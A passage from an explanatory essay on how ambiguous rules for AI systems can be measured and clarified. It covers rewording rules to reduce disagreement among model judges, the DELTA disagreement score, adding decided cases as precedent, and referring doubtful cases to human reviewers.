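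The other remedy is to change the wording until different readings lead to the same verdict. One model played twelve judges, each given a different instruction. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that reduced disagreement among the judges. In one version, they also rewarded the smaller model for staying close to the original text. They tested the results on 5,000 new conversations.

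| Original requirement | Rewritten requirement | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
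| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people compared the old and new rules. For each of these five rules, most of them found no substantial change in meaning, so the model's verdicts depended on differences in wording that most readers thought minor.

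Some of those differences matter, though. A reply must do something to oppose torture, but it can avoid condoning torture by never mentioning it. The soup recipe therefore plainly complies with the new rule, but it may not comply with the old one. For the first three rules, much of the improvement may come from replacing a duty with a prohibition that most ordinary conversations satisfy. The last two rules still impose a duty, and their scores don't show whether the judges now agree that the recipe complies or that it doesn't.

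A program that rewrites rules only to increase agreement among judges can change a rule's meaning. In one failed rewrite, it replaced the rule about long-term risks to humanity with a demand for at least one original "song or rhyme" that teaches good behaviour. Judges can easily check whether a reply contains a song, but the new rule has almost nothing to do with the old one. The human reviewers rejected it, and He and colleagues conclude that people need to review the final wording. They also acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a rewritten rule matches what the rule's makers intended.

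### When the models agree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that this approach treats disagreement as noise. They argue that when models give different answers about what serves humanity, it is a sign that reasonable people could disagree too. The researchers would still be concerned if every model gave the same verdict, perhaps more so, because users would see a consensus that doesn't exist.

They are right that agreement among models does not show that a reading is right. Models learn from similar text, and companies build many products on the same few models, so several systems can share one mistake. Five chatbots could all define "toboggan" as a sled and misread a customer in Alabama who used the word to mean a hat. Twelve judges played by one model are even less independent. Their agreement can show that a verdict holds under twelve instructions, but not that people would accept it.

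Disagreement among models doesn't show that a question is open either, because one of them may have made a mistake. A weak model, for example, might overlook the word "not". To find out whether a rule is unclear to the people it affects, someone has to compare the models' answers with those people's answers.

### Measuring disagreement case by case

Dong and colleagues define a rule's ambiguity as how much its readers can be expected to disagree about what it permits and prohibits in particular cases. Their measure, DELTA, needs a set of rules, a set of cases and a group of raters. Each rater judges separately whether a rule permits a case and whether the rule prohibits it.

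They ask both questions because the answers are not always opposites. Suppose a teacher forbids pupils to use AI for homework, and a pupil uses it to quiz herself on the course. A rater may think the rule neither prohibits this nor clearly permits it. DELTA scores each rater's view as 1 for permitted, 0 for prohibited and ½ if the two answers don't settle it. If the average across raters is *x*, the case's disagreement score is 4*x*(1 − *x*). When eight raters out of ten say a case is permitted and two say it is prohibited, *x* is 0.8 and the score is 0.64. An even split scores 1. The rule's score is the average over all the cases.

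The score can also be split into two parts, one measuring how undecided individual raters are and the other how far they differ from each other. For the canoes that divided Tobia's participants, this would help show whether people held firm but opposite views or were all unsure. Both groups would score 1 on DELTA, but the score would come entirely from differences between raters in the first case and entirely from indecision in the second.

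Because human raters are expensive, Dong and colleagues also built a version with simulated raters. GPT-5 generates the cases and a range of fictional people with opposing interests, such as a university administrator and a student activist. Gemini 2.5 Flash then writes a paragraph about each person's values and judges the cases as that person might.

To compare the simulation with real people, the researchers wrote 20 university policies on speech, from vague to precise, and took 20 cases from real campus controversies. Thirty Americans, divided evenly among Republicans, Democrats and independents, rated each policy. The simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relationship. This is a moderate match on one subject, so the simulation can't replace testing rules on people, but it might help a drafter decide which to test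 first.

Asking a model directly to rate a policy's ambiguity from 1 to 7 worked much less well, even when the prompt told it to imagine how people might disagree. The researchers also wrote 20 policies that were either worded confidently but open to dispute, or worded vaguely but likely to produce agreement. The direct ratings put these in nearly the reverse of the correct order, while simulated DELTA ranked all ten policies designed to produce agreement as the least ambiguous. The researchers designed this test to expose the weakness of direct ratings, and they acknowledge that their own method might fail on other examples.

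Asking a model more specific questions about clarity can work better. Dong and colleagues report that Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal had a model score prediction-market contracts, which pay out if a stated event happens, against a checklist written for the purpose. If we picked one contract that later led to a dispute and one that didn't, the disputed one would score as less clear about 75 per cent of the time. The test is useful because the disputes were real, but each subject needs its own checklist.

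### Adding decided cases to rules

Another way to clarify a rule is to attach examples of how it applies. In *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, Caputo (2024) starts from Hart's account of the penumbra and argues that precedents gradually map it, making court decisions easier to predict.

Caputo would add this process to public consultations on rules for AI. Suppose a participant supports the principle that a model should be fair. A language model would generate examples of the principle in use, and she would mark the ones that match what she means. Researchers could then look for cases that people decide the same way even though they chose different principles. Here he follows the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that people can often agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. For example, two people might both want a chatbot to refuse to write a fake review,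 one because the review is dishonest and the other because it hurts competing shops.

Such an agreement settles the example but gives less guidance about the next case. If a novelist wants a fake review for a character to read aloud, the person worried about competing shops won't object, while the other may need to consider whether fiction can be dishonest. Without an agreed reason, a model can't tell which features of the first case matter.

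Caputo had not tested the proposal, and he recognised that a model might generate mostly typical examples, which would illustrate the core but not the penumbra. Dong and colleagues partly solve this problem by showing a model two competing rules and asking for cases that comply with one but violate the other. This steers the model towards cases where readings diverge, though the method may still miss cases that nobody writing the rules would have anticipated.

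### Wording, precedent or a person

Tighter wording works best for doubts that a drafter can foresee. Snell's insurer got a clear answer by asking about recreational equipment, although "landscaping" remained unclear. But a specific rule can also give a clear but wrong answer in a case its makers never considered. Politicians sometimes prefer loose wording because they expect it to attract people who disagree about the details. Dong and colleagues found that more ambiguous statements did not win more support across opposing groups in online consultations in Taiwan and Austria. In British discussion groups, such statements had fewer strong supporters than clearer ones and about as many opponents. These findings are only correlations, but they weaken one argument for leaving a rule vague.

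Precedent is useful when the same doubts recur in slightly different forms, as in content moderation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest asking a model whether a new post is more like an example that moderators allowed or one that they prohibited, and why. Someone with authority must decide those examples first, and the model must still judge which similarities matter. A bad early decision can also affect many later cases. Courts limit this risk by deciding cases narrowly or by leaving questions open until they need to answer them. Developers should do the same, and record the reason for each decision so that others can challenge it.

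The best way to deal with an unforeseen case is to refer it to a person, provided that something shows that it is doubtful. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a method where a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to a case. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who write the policy, who can decide it and revise the text. The method makes good use of a model's sensitivity to wording, but it misses any case where every paraphrase produces the same mistake.

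Referral also takes time and staff. If a company referred every conversation on which He and colleagues' five models did not all agree, people would have to review 86 per cent of conversations because of the rule about humanity's benefit by itself. The company could refer only close splits, or only cases where a mistake would do serious harm, and accept more errors elsewhere. It should probably rewrite a rule that causes so many referrals.

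Somebody must also decide what happens while a case awaits an answer. Snell's insurer could ask a court what its policy covered, but the passengers in GPT-4's imaginary lift would be shut in until a person replied. Opening the doors in the meantime might expose them to infection. The designers have to choose whether the doors open or stay closed before they know who will be inside.
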